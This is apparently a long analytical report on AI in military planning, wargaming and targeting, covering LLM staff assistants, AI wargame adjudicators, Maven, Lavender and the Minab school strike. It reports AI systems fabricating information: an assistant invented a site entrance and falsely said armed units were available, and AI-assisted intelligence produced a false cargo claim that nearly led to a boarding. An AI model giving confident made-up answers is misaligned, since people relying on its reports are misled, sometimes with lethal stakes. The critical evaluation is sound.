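The AI briefing reached what the article calls 60 per cent equivalence to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw. The agents wrote clearer mission statements than the students did, but left out the risk assessment because of a gap in their instructions. "Equivalence" is an odd measure because it treats the students' briefing as perfect, so the agents would score lower for noticing something the students had missed. It also doesn't reflect how much each omission matters, though a commander can manage without a diagram more easily than without a risk assessment.

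### A distracting assistant

Faster advice doesn't always help the person who receives it. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten employees of the simulation company CAE guarded an industrial site on a screen. They used a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to investigate and deal with intruders, attacks and false alarms. Each person did an easy version with five threats and a hard one with 14, both with and without an AI assistant that suggested the next step.

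The assistant didn't help them deal with more threats. In the hard version, they resolved about 42 per cent without it and 41 per cent with it. They also investigated fewer threats with it, 67 per cent rather than 84, a difference of about two of the 14. The assistant's text may have drawn their attention away from the simulation. Eye tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the text and watched the simulation about 25 per cent less than they did without the assistant.

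The research team judged most of the suggestions credible but didn't measure their accuracy. The assistant made up a location for the site's main entrance, and it told one person who asked for more armed units that some were available, though there were none. It also sometimes revealed threats before they occurred, because the researchers had loaded it with the scenario files.

Ten civilians with no military experience can't represent a trained staff, and Price and colleagues admit that the task may have been too simple to need an adviser. A better screen might also have removed much of the problem. But the Air Force trial compared tools with people and did not test what happens when people have to watch the tool and the battle at once. On this evidence, a duty officer in the middle of a fight may be better off without a stream of text, even if the text is sensible.

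### Ten disguised battles

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) compared three models with six officers, from new second lieutenants to colonels with more than 32 years' service. Each analysed ten battles taken from published wargame scenarios. The researchers removed names, dates and places so that the models couldn't rely on memorised outcomes, and no model could identify any of the battles.

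For each battle the researchers listed about 30 facts that a good analysis should state, such as why an attack stalled. They then calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (*P*, the share of a participant's claims that were right) with recall (*R*, the share of the listed facts that the participant mentioned):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The best officer, a captain, scored 0.893. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.874, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.865 and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.806. The two second lieutenants averaged 0.848, less than Claude and o3, both models from early 2025. Officers were better at judging terrain, such as who could see whom from a ridge, while Claude was better at tracing how one setback would lead to others.

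Several things weaken the comparison. Everyone named the right winner in all ten battles, which suggests that the descriptions made the winner fairly obvious. At least two of the "historical" battles never took place, including a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in 1977, so the games' designers must have supplied some of the correct answers. The researchers ran each model five times but scored only the fifth run. They say in one place that they fixed this choice in advance and in another that they based it on the quality of the answers. Above all, explaining a battle is a different skill from planning one, and nobody had to carry out the captain's or the models' ideas.

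### Writing scenarios and playing the enemy

On 30 November 2026, a senior Air Force official predicted that AI would transform military wargames (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). How much it has already changed them depends on the task it is used for.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland, is building war-gaming tools under the name GenWar. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes software that automates much of the work of designing and setting up a game. A model can quickly produce a plausible order and a set of enemy forces, but it is harder to think of what everyone else has forgotten.

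*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 exercise at the U.S. Army War College in which students used Donovan, a GPT-4o system, while drafting a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students overlooked Taiwan, and the model's output never mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot, by design, reason about a situation with no precedent. One failure by one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since Taiwan is hardly an unprecedented concern and the students missed it too. But the failure does give planners reason not to expect a model to fill gaps in a scenario unless someone asks it to look for them.

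AI can also play the enemy. In one GenWar tool, language models act as advisers and enemy leaders whom human players can question, according to Johns Hopkins APL. The U.S. Marine Corps has announced an online tournament against a different kind of AI, made by the company Strategy Robot, that uses game theory to adjust its plans during play (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*). The tournament was due to run from 1 December 2026 until April, with a language model to help players review their mistakes.

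Officers can probably learn a lot from an opponent that adapts, but a program built to win may fight in ways that no real enemy would. A staff testing a particular plan needs an opponent with the enemy's habits, equipment and blind spots. Beating officers in a tournament would not show that a program has these.

### China's simulated commander

Chinese military researchers have also tried to imitate a human commander's experience, ways of thinking and personality, including flaws. Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, describes their "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of the National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. A team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing presented it in a Chinese journal in May 2024. The program holds supreme command in large simulated wars involving every branch of the Chinese military, and it operates only in the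 laboratory.

It isn't clear that the virtual commander was the world's first AI commander. In 2017 a Chinese program called Prophet 1.0 beat human teams by seven games to one, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* already described it as an initial "AI commander". China also has a wargaming system called War Skull, whose second version appeared in 2020. Defense One (2025) reports that its value in real combat is uncertain, because such systems can behave unpredictably in complex situations. The same doubt applies to the virtual commander, however well it performs in simulations.

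None of this shows that China intends to let a program command troops. War on the Rocks notes that the Chinese military's official newspaper repeatedly assures readers that final authority and responsibility belong to a human commander. These assurances are evidence of policy, not practice, but the claim that China is testing AI as a substitute for distrusted generals goes well beyond what is publicly known about the laboratory in Shijiazhuang.

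### Letting AI decide who won the fight

A program has more power as the adjudicator than as the enemy, because the staff will believe that a plan works if the adjudicator rules that it does. In Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim*, the language model only translates a player's typed English orders into instructions for an established simulation called AFSIM, which calculates the result from physics-based models of the forces. The language model therefore can't invent losses, though it might misunderstand an order.

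Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes how students at the Command and General Staff College gave a language model doctrine, orders and tables of each side's capabilities, then had it adjudicate two plans turn by turn. When the students described their own side's moves in detail, the rulings consistently favoured their side. Shorter descriptions produced results that they found more realistic. This bias towards detailed descriptions is a serious weakness, because a staff that likes its plan will naturally describe it at length.

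In one turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model's result left the friendly force with 75 per cent of its strength and the enemy with 40 per cent. The students thought this absurdly optimistic and asked the model to explain it. The result assumed that aircraft and artillery would be fully effective, while the students had unconsciously disregarded them. When they reran the turn with weak air and artillery support, the friendly force fell to 55 per cent.

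The article concludes that the first ruling was sound, but the reruns show only that the model's numbers moved in a sensible direction when its assumptions changed. Nobody checked the numbers against another simulation or a real battle. The students did, however, discover an assumption they hadn't known they were making because they disputed the result.

Asking the same model again can also change who wins. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 378 actions from nine games in which a 20-sided die settles each action. Suppose a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success, which the rulebook turns into a target of 9. If the die shows 10 and the player's arguments add 2, the total of 12 beats the target and the action succeeds. Given the same action and roll, Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

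Epstein kept the rolls fixed and varied how much freedom the AI had:

| Who sets the target | Outcomes that changed when the same AI ruled again |
|---|---|
| The rulebook alone | None, by design |
| An AI that may adjust the rulebook's target | 2.9% (Claude Opus 5), 6.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| An AI that sets the target itself | 15.9% (Claude Opus 5), 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

These rates compound over a game. If a brigade's wargame depended on ten independent rulings and each had a 15 per cent chance of changing on a second run, the chance of at least one change would be 80 per cent. At 4.5 per cent per ruling, it would be 37 per cent.

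A panel of four AIs changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only eight. A staff that looked only at that number would miss that the panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's for about one action in nine.

The games were about investigating a cybersecurity incident and used scripted players, so the rates may differ in a simulated battle. Epstein also stresses that a consistent ruling isn't necessarily correct. The rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it starts from the player's own estimate of the odds, so anyone who exaggerates gets an easier target. The best arrangement for a staff is probably to calculate losses with a simulation or a table, let an AI adjust them only within limits and with stated reasons, and rerun any ruling the plan depends on.

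### Finding the lesson in a large game

The last job is to work out what can be learned from a game. Johns Hopkins APL hopes that analysts will run hundreds of games in days and search the results for patterns. This would be a great improvement for headquarters that manage one game or none, provided that the patterns come from the war being simulated and not from the model's own tendencies. If the same model plays every leader, its tendency to escalate will show up in every game.

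The U.S. Naval War College tried AI analysis in Global 21, a game with over 700 participants that ran 20 hours a day for nine days. Analysts fed game data to an AI system called MAGE and to several language models, then compared MAGE's findings with their own. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that AI tools can struggle to distinguish important player decisions and events from background noise. The AI and the new simulation software also required more people, computers and space, even though the staff was already very large, so small staffs may not save labour by using such tools.

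Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would go further and keep language models out of any wargame that informs plans or doctrine until there is a safety case, a documented, auditable argument that the game is safe to rely on. Matlin is referring to open-ended strategic games, in which the model's output determines both what a country attempts and what happens next. The requirement seems excessive for a brigade that wants a quick check on a river crossing and will question the answer, but reasonable for a game that could change how an army fights.

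### What the judges counted

The trials differ in who judged the results, and that affects how far to trust them.

| Trial | Who judged | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT in StarCraft II | Scoring rules for the simulated mission | Bridges crossed, units destroyed and units lost |
| Air Force, third DASH trial | The Air Force | Speed, viability and tactical validity |
| Staff college, mission analysis | Apparently the people who ran it | Similarity to the students' briefing |
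| Staff college, wargame | The students' sense of what was realistic | Each side's remaining strength |
| CAE's assistant | The simulator's records, and the research team for credibility | Threats investigated and resolved, response time, workload |
| Ten disguised battles | Two officers who didn't know who had written each answer | Facts about the battle |

Harm to civilians does not appear in the last column. COA-GPT's unit list contained only friendly and hostile units. A lost civilian wandered into CAE's site, but the correct response, sending the guard to help, was counted as resolving another threat. One of the ten battles involved defending a humanitarian post under strict rules of engagement, yet the researchers did not score civilian harm separately.

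Developers improve what their customers measure. If an army chooses planning software only by speed and tactical validity, developers will improve those qualities, and staff will have to account for hospitals and other civilian sites without the software's help. Scoring plans on risk to civilians as well would not be hard, because the simulator that counts lost tanks could also count the houses within range of each planned strike.

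According to Wilcox and Metcalf, a team playing a game about the Pacific at the Army War College on 18 July 2025 asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players needed 30 minutes of play to notice. Even then one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. This accident is the closest the published accounts come to a test of whether staff catch errors in an AI's plans, since none describes planting errors deliberately.

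Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and no other team received an equally flawed plan from a human planner. The players caught the error only after the game had begun to go wrong, which would have been too late in a real operation. Researchers could easily run a proper test by giving several staffs the same polished plan with a few faults, such as a bridge too weak for tanks or a village missing from the map. They could tell half the staffs that a person wrote it, then count how many faults each staff found before the approval briefing.

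### Hours saved and practice lost

In the staff college trial, the agents saved 66 hours of labour that officers would otherwise have spent practising how to read an order, argue about the enemy and find out what they had missed. The college's students are already experienced, but a lieutenant or captain who starts out with the agents may never do this work without them.

The article in Small Wars Journal acknowledges this worry but argues that good use of AI can sharpen officers' skills by leaving them more time to frame problems and make ethical judgements. That could be true, but the trial didn't test it, and it doesn't address Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's warning that officers who get little practice may not recognise a bad plan. Wilcox and Metcalf add that good staff officers feel they own a problem because soldiers' lives depend on their work, but that ownership is harder to feel when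 AI produces the plan in ten seconds.

AI could also give junior officers more practice. A captain who now takes part in a handful of full wargames a year could play one every evening against a program and review the mistakes afterwards. The software could therefore build officers' skill by playing the enemy, which gives them more decisions to make, or erode it by writing the plan, which leaves them fewer.

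For a brigade that has six hours to plan an attack, the time saved is probably worth the lost practice, so long as the staff spends some of that time checking the plan. In a school, the practice matters more than the time saved, because the purpose of the exercise is to train the students. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before they consult the AI, and that training show them how the models fail. The Army Research Laboratory intends to study which skills planners will need most. To find out what skills planners have lost, researchers could ask two groups of captains, one with a year of planning with the agents and one without, to plan a brigade attack with the network switched off.

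## AI-assisted command and targeting in recent wars

The United States has used AI to help find targets in Somalia, Iraq, Syria and Iran, and Israel has used it in Gaza. Wars are the only place to see how officers use the software under the pressure of a campaign, but they are poor experiments. Armies keep most of the details secret, and much of what the public knows comes from leaks and from groups that count the dead.

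### How Maven turns sensor data into targets

The Maven Smart System is the main software through which U.S. forces see what AI has detected. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Marine colonel Drew Cukor proposed using AI to analyse drone video, and the Pentagon approved the project in April 2017. The demonstration that convinced the deputy secretary of defence put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain kind of object appeared. The data company Palantir later built the platform now called the Maven Smart System.

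A target moves through the system roughly like this:

1. Satellites, drones, radars and other sensors send in data, and intelligence reports are added to it, as *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) describes.
2. Image-recognition models mark objects such as vehicles and people.
3. The software shows these detections on one screen together with the other data.
4. Analysts accept or reject the detections, and the staff turns some of them into target nominations.
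5. A commander decides whether to attack, and the staff passes the target to a unit that can hit it.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide whether to strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. That makes it decision support with a human in the loop. But one officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who used Maven to help Ukraine when he commanded the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, agreed that it was a weapons system and predicted that "all this stuff will become automated".

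An officer who accepts every recommendation from a targeting program will be wrong as often as the program is. Air Force Times puts Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. It also describes an Air Force targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, with a confidence score of 90 per cent. The general who disclosed this called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data. Newer models may do much better, but a confidence score is of little use until someone has compared it with results in similar terrain and weather.

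The best-known claim for Maven comes from Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, who reported in 2024 that about 20 people using it in the 18th Airborne Corps could match the output of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had some 2,000. The corps had worked this way largely in exercises, and computers and communications had improved in other ways in the two decades since the invasion. The comparison also covers only output, not whether the 20 would catch as many mistakes.

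If each group had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, with everyone working a 12-hour shift, the 2,000 people would have 24 hours of labour for each target, and the 20 would have about 14 minutes if they did nothing else. The larger staff probably spent most of its time copying, formatting and telephoning, which software does better. But its members also spent some time assessing the same target separately and disagreeing about it, and a staff that cuts its numbers by 99 per cent has to decide deliberately to keep those separate assessments.

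### Ukraine and the Delta system

Maven's reputation comes largely from its use in Ukraine. By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", a name meant to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. They often gave a possible target's elevation, the time and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus reports that the corps passed on 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

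The Ukrainians then had to decide whether to fire. This could be a good check, since a second army with its own drones and informants can look at the place for itself. But each army could also assume that the other had done the checking. Nobody has published how many points of interest the Ukrainians examined and rejected.

Ukraine's own system, Delta, gathers reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people onto a digital map that units can open on ordinary laptops and tablets. It is mainly for sharing information, and human commanders decide what to do with it. A lieutenant who knows that a family is still living in a farmhouse can use Delta to tell gunners he has never met. But a mistaken symbol on the map spreads just as easily, and several units may treat it as confirmed because they can all see it.

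Many of the drone crews who use this shared picture watch their targets through a camera until impact, so they have more opportunity to feel pity than an officer approving names on a list. That opportunity is not enough to ensure restraint. Russian drone crews have attacked Ukrainian civilians, even though an operator steering a small drone at a person can usually see whom he is about to hit.

### Somalia before and after Maven

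Maven's first models went to Somalia in December 2017. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars published with The Intercept that November, compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

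| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to U.S. forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, the 153 strikes in the second period would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths are due to a higher average per strike, but the first period had so few strikes that this increase could be chance.

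Maven's designers wanted an increase in strikes, since the project was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. But three other changes at about the same time could each have produced more strikes and more deaths without AI. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

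The software may not have been running for part of the second period. Kraus recounts that the special operations troops in Somalia found it useless at first and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they got some value from it. During one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human analysts had missed, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. Manson's book reports even lower accuracy for the first generation of models in unfamiliar terrain, under 30 per cent and sometimes under 10. The software can't have caused any deaths while it was disconnected, and it may have caused few while troops distrusted it.

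A better comparison would start in March 2017 instead of December 2015. The looser rules were in force for nine months before Maven arrived, so comparing those months with the period afterwards would hold the rules roughly constant. Airwars includes those nine months in the "before" period. A list of which strikes used AI would be even better, but the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to Palantir, whose spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". But looser rules would have kept a modest improvement from showing in the figures.

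The officers who approved these strikes and the crews who watched the video could have stopped them. Under the old rule, an officer who wasn't sure had to hold fire, whether or not he cared about the people below. Once the rule was gone, more depended on his conscience. The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation of a 2018 drone strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The investigators acknowledged both deaths but found that the unit had followed standard procedures. It is not publicly known whether Maven played any part. The case shows that an inquiry can find a wrongful result but nobody at fault, even when people made the decision.

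### A correct detection that killed two farm workers

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from a day's work at an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

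The program correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody then wrongly decided that a vehicle on that road was a threat. A more accurate detector would also have found it, and without any detector the three men would probably have driven home. People who claim that accurate AI protects civilians usually assume that better detection leads to better judgement about what is detected. At Barisha, the detection gave a commander in the middle of a raid one more thing to judge, with very little time.

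He could have stopped the attack, but Shabibi does not report what he knew about the vehicle or the people in it. With his own men in the middle of a raid, any empathy he felt was likely for them. The U.S. military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

Supporters of Maven point to a drone strike carried out without it, which killed ten Afghan civilians during the American withdrawal from Kabul in 2021. A member of the Maven team argued that those ten would have lived if protests by Google's employees had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. He might be right, since software that picked out children in the video could have made the crew hesitate. But nobody has publicly tested such software on that footage, so his claim about this one strike is a guess.

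The U.S. military may not know what AI software contributed to its own strikes. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars reports that the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that month that the AI system Maven had helped identify the targets. An investigation described in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) found that the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command later said that it "did not know" what the software had contributed. Without a record of which strikes relied on AI, the military can't work out how often the AI is wrong.

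### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military has used at least two systems to help produce targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender deals with people. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected members.

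By that account, as Keating summarises it, officers often acted as a "rubber stamp", although they knew that the system was wrong in up to 10 per cent of cases. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. If the figures are right, up to 3,700 of the 37,000 had been marked wrongly. Checking a target's sex would catch only the errors in which the system had marked a woman, and would not help a policeman, a fighter's relative, or a man who had been given a fighter's old telephone.

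The Israeli military denied this account in a statement to The Guardian, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that an attack would be lawful.

These accounts overlap more than they seem to. A database that combines many sources can easily produce a score, and the dispute is largely over how officers used that score. The military described its rules, while +972's sources described what they said happened on shift, and tired people under pressure often depart from rules. Later reporting has made the military's account harder to accept in full. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued at the start of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike in many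 cases, and that the military often estimated how many people were in a building from mobile phone use in the wider neighbourhood. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that it followed the law. This reporting does not confirm the 10 per cent figure, which still rests on anonymous sources.

Much of the harm that +972 describes came from rules that people set, not from errors. According to its sources, the army attacked suspected fighters at home at night because they were easier to find there, and accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill a junior fighter. Strikes under these rules would have killed families even if Lavender had identified every fighter correctly.

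An officer had 20 seconds in which he could reject a target, but he saw only a name and some data, and the family appeared at most as an estimate. One officer said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. He said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The first sentence of that quote matches Arkin's argument for robots that feel no rage, and the second matches the critics' argument about moral distance. He seems to have found both true. Although his grief didn't affect which names were chosen, grieving officers and their superiors still decided how many bystanders could die.

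### The school at Minab

The American and Israeli attack on Iran began at 9.45 am local time on Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day. Within two hours, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Amnesty International (2026) cites a provincial governor who put the strike at 10.45, and United Nations investigators place it between 10.30 and 11.30.

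The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been inside the base until a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016, roughly ten years or more before the strike, according to satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its account in September. Its investigators interviewed 73 people for the whole report and examined satellite images, videos and weapon fragments. They counted seven explosions across the school and the base, including two that hit the school a short time apart (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes*, 2026). After the first missile hit downstairs, children went up to the floor above, where the second missile killed many of them. The mission found that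 the building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. Human Rights Watch (2026) had reached much the same view a week after the attack.

The mission counted at least 156 dead. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 killed and 95 wounded, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children. All three agree that most of the victims were children.

The Americans aimed at the building, but that does not show they knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission concluded they acted recklessly, that their failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). In *Parsing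 the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the lawyer Gabor Rona argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

### Old data, speed, staff cuts and software

People have blamed the strike on four different things, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

**Old data** is the best-supported explanation. People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. Sources in a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to an intelligence error on the target list. U.S. databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

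Outdated data was only part of the problem, because the correct information was already in American files but did not reach the officers who needed it. An analyst had left a note that the site was a school, and the people preparing the strike missed it, according to The Decoder, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg. The military had been slow to move from an old targeting database to its replacement.

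The length of the target list probably explains the strike on the school better than speed does. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A staff preparing that many targets for the first day has less attention to give to each. Officers were not under the time pressure that Patriot crews faced in 2003, because a school is a fixed target and they had probably picked it well before the missiles arrived, within two hours of the war's first strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, a shorter list might have made little military difference.

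Staff cuts removed people whose job was to think about civilians. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026). Central Command's own team for assessing civilian casualties fell from ten people to one, Air Force Times reported, citing Politico. The cuts came before the deaths, but current and former members of the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented them. The database entry had already been wrong for years before the cuts, while the centre still had its staff. The lost staff might have caught the error in a final review, and they would have found out sooner what had happened.

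The role of **software** is the hardest to judge. Maven supported nearly all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so it very likely played some part in this one. In a letter quoted in TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*, members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it. No public answer has settled these questions. Former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended. That may be true, but the design can still be criticized, because nobody had set up the system to flag a target that looked like a school on an ordinary online map.

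The four problems also made each other worse. An old entry does no harm if someone has time to check it against a recent image, and a long list does less harm if a separate team checks it for schools and hospitals. In this case the data was wrong, the list was long, and most of that team was gone.

### What the Pentagon has published and changed

The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 22 September 2026, almost seven months after the strike. The public knows about it only from leaks. The preliminary finding that the United States was responsible reached newspapers on 11 March. The completed findings went to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay since then to the failures going back years and involving several layers of possible mistakes. A U.S. official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost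 immediately that the school's site had been hit.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to an official admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. One of the main things the Minab case could show is whether an inquiry can trace an AI-assisted mistake to particular people and their choices, but it can't while the findings stay secret.

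Central Command has nevertheless acted on some of what it learned. It made dozens of changes to the software with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Targeting staff also use more public information about civilian activity near a target and have stricter procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

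These are sensible changes, because they give reviewers information from outside the database that contained the error. But Maven still can't correct the military's official databases, so the same error could return in the next plan, which still worries some defence officials. The software also now checks part of its own work, and if reviewers start to treat the absence of a flag as proof that nothing is wrong with a target, they will overlook any errors the new checks don't catch.

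Several people could have stopped the strike, including the officers who wrote the coordinates, the reviewers and lawyers who looked at the list, and the commander who approved it. On the public evidence, they believed they were attacking part of a naval base. An officer who believed that would have approved the strike whether he was kind or cruel. The sailors who launched the Tomahawk missiles couldn't see the people at the target either, because the missiles fly to coordinates from far away.

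Empathy could still have mattered earlier, because someone who pictures the people inside a building is more likely to ask for a new photograph of it. A photograph taken on a school morning might have shown children in the yard. An army can't rely on each officer to check 1,000 buildings this way, so it helps to employ people whose only job is to do so. The Pentagon cut those jobs. According to The Intercept, it also scrapped a database of civilian harm and was developing an AI assistant to speed up the assessments.

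In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their warning, but slower approval would probably not have prevented it if the people approving it had read the same database.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

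During the war with Iran, the U.S. military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from an "entirely false" intelligence report by an analyst who had used AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. CNN disclosed the episode on 18 September 2026, and Keating retells it. One of CNN's sources thought the episode had "almost started a war".

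The error therefore passed from one analyst to everyone who read the report, and then to the officers who planned the boarding and the crews who took off. Anyone along the way could have asked where the claim about the cargo came from, but apparently most did not, or they accepted the answer. A claim in a finished report looks the same whether it came from a photograph, an informant or a chatbot that made it up.

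CNN did not explain how the analyst had used the AI, so it is hard to say how much the software was to blame. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out how uncertain their sources are. AI, she said, makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. In most laboratory studies of deference, people know that the advice comes from a machine, but the officers who planned the boarding may not have known that AI was involved, in which case even a strong distrust of machines would not have helped them.

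Empathy would not have done much either, because the planners did not intend to kill anyone. They needed a sceptic like Petrov, who asked whether the evidence made sense. They also had time, which the children in Minab did not. Boarding a ship takes hours to prepare, and the military can call it off until the first sailor climbs the side, whereas a missile aimed at a building leaves no chance to check again. Somebody used those hours to find the mistake, but CNN's account leaves out who did so and how.

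## National directives and company limits on lethal AI

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human control probably adds nothing to the legal duty to verify a target in a case like the Minab school strike, because the rule covers weapons and Maven is a decision-support system.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

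The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many people take it to require a human in the loop, but it never uses that phrase, and a commander can exercise judgement earlier, by deciding where to release such a weapon and for how long. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official at the time who later co-wrote the West Point aircraft study, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

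The directive places most duties on designers and testers. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or request the operator's instructions. It must also show operators its status and give them a clear way to switch functions on and off. The commander must use the weapon as its designers and testers intended, take "appropriate care" to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and get approval before using it in a way that would need a senior review.

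The duty to get approval could matter a good deal in battle. An attack drone sent at four howitzers in an orchard counts as semi-autonomous because an operator has picked a specific group of targets. A colonel would need approval to release the same drone against any howitzer in the valley, because howitzers in general are not a specific group. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. With those weapons, the rule may be all that stops an officer under pressure from changing the setting.

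Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revised directive, like the original, left its central phrase ambiguous. CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase had long been a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant. Loose wording can be justified because a ship's crew under missile attack and a staff planning next week's strikes need different amounts of judgement. But it also allows a commander accused of using too little judgement to argue that almost any amount was appropriate.

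### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

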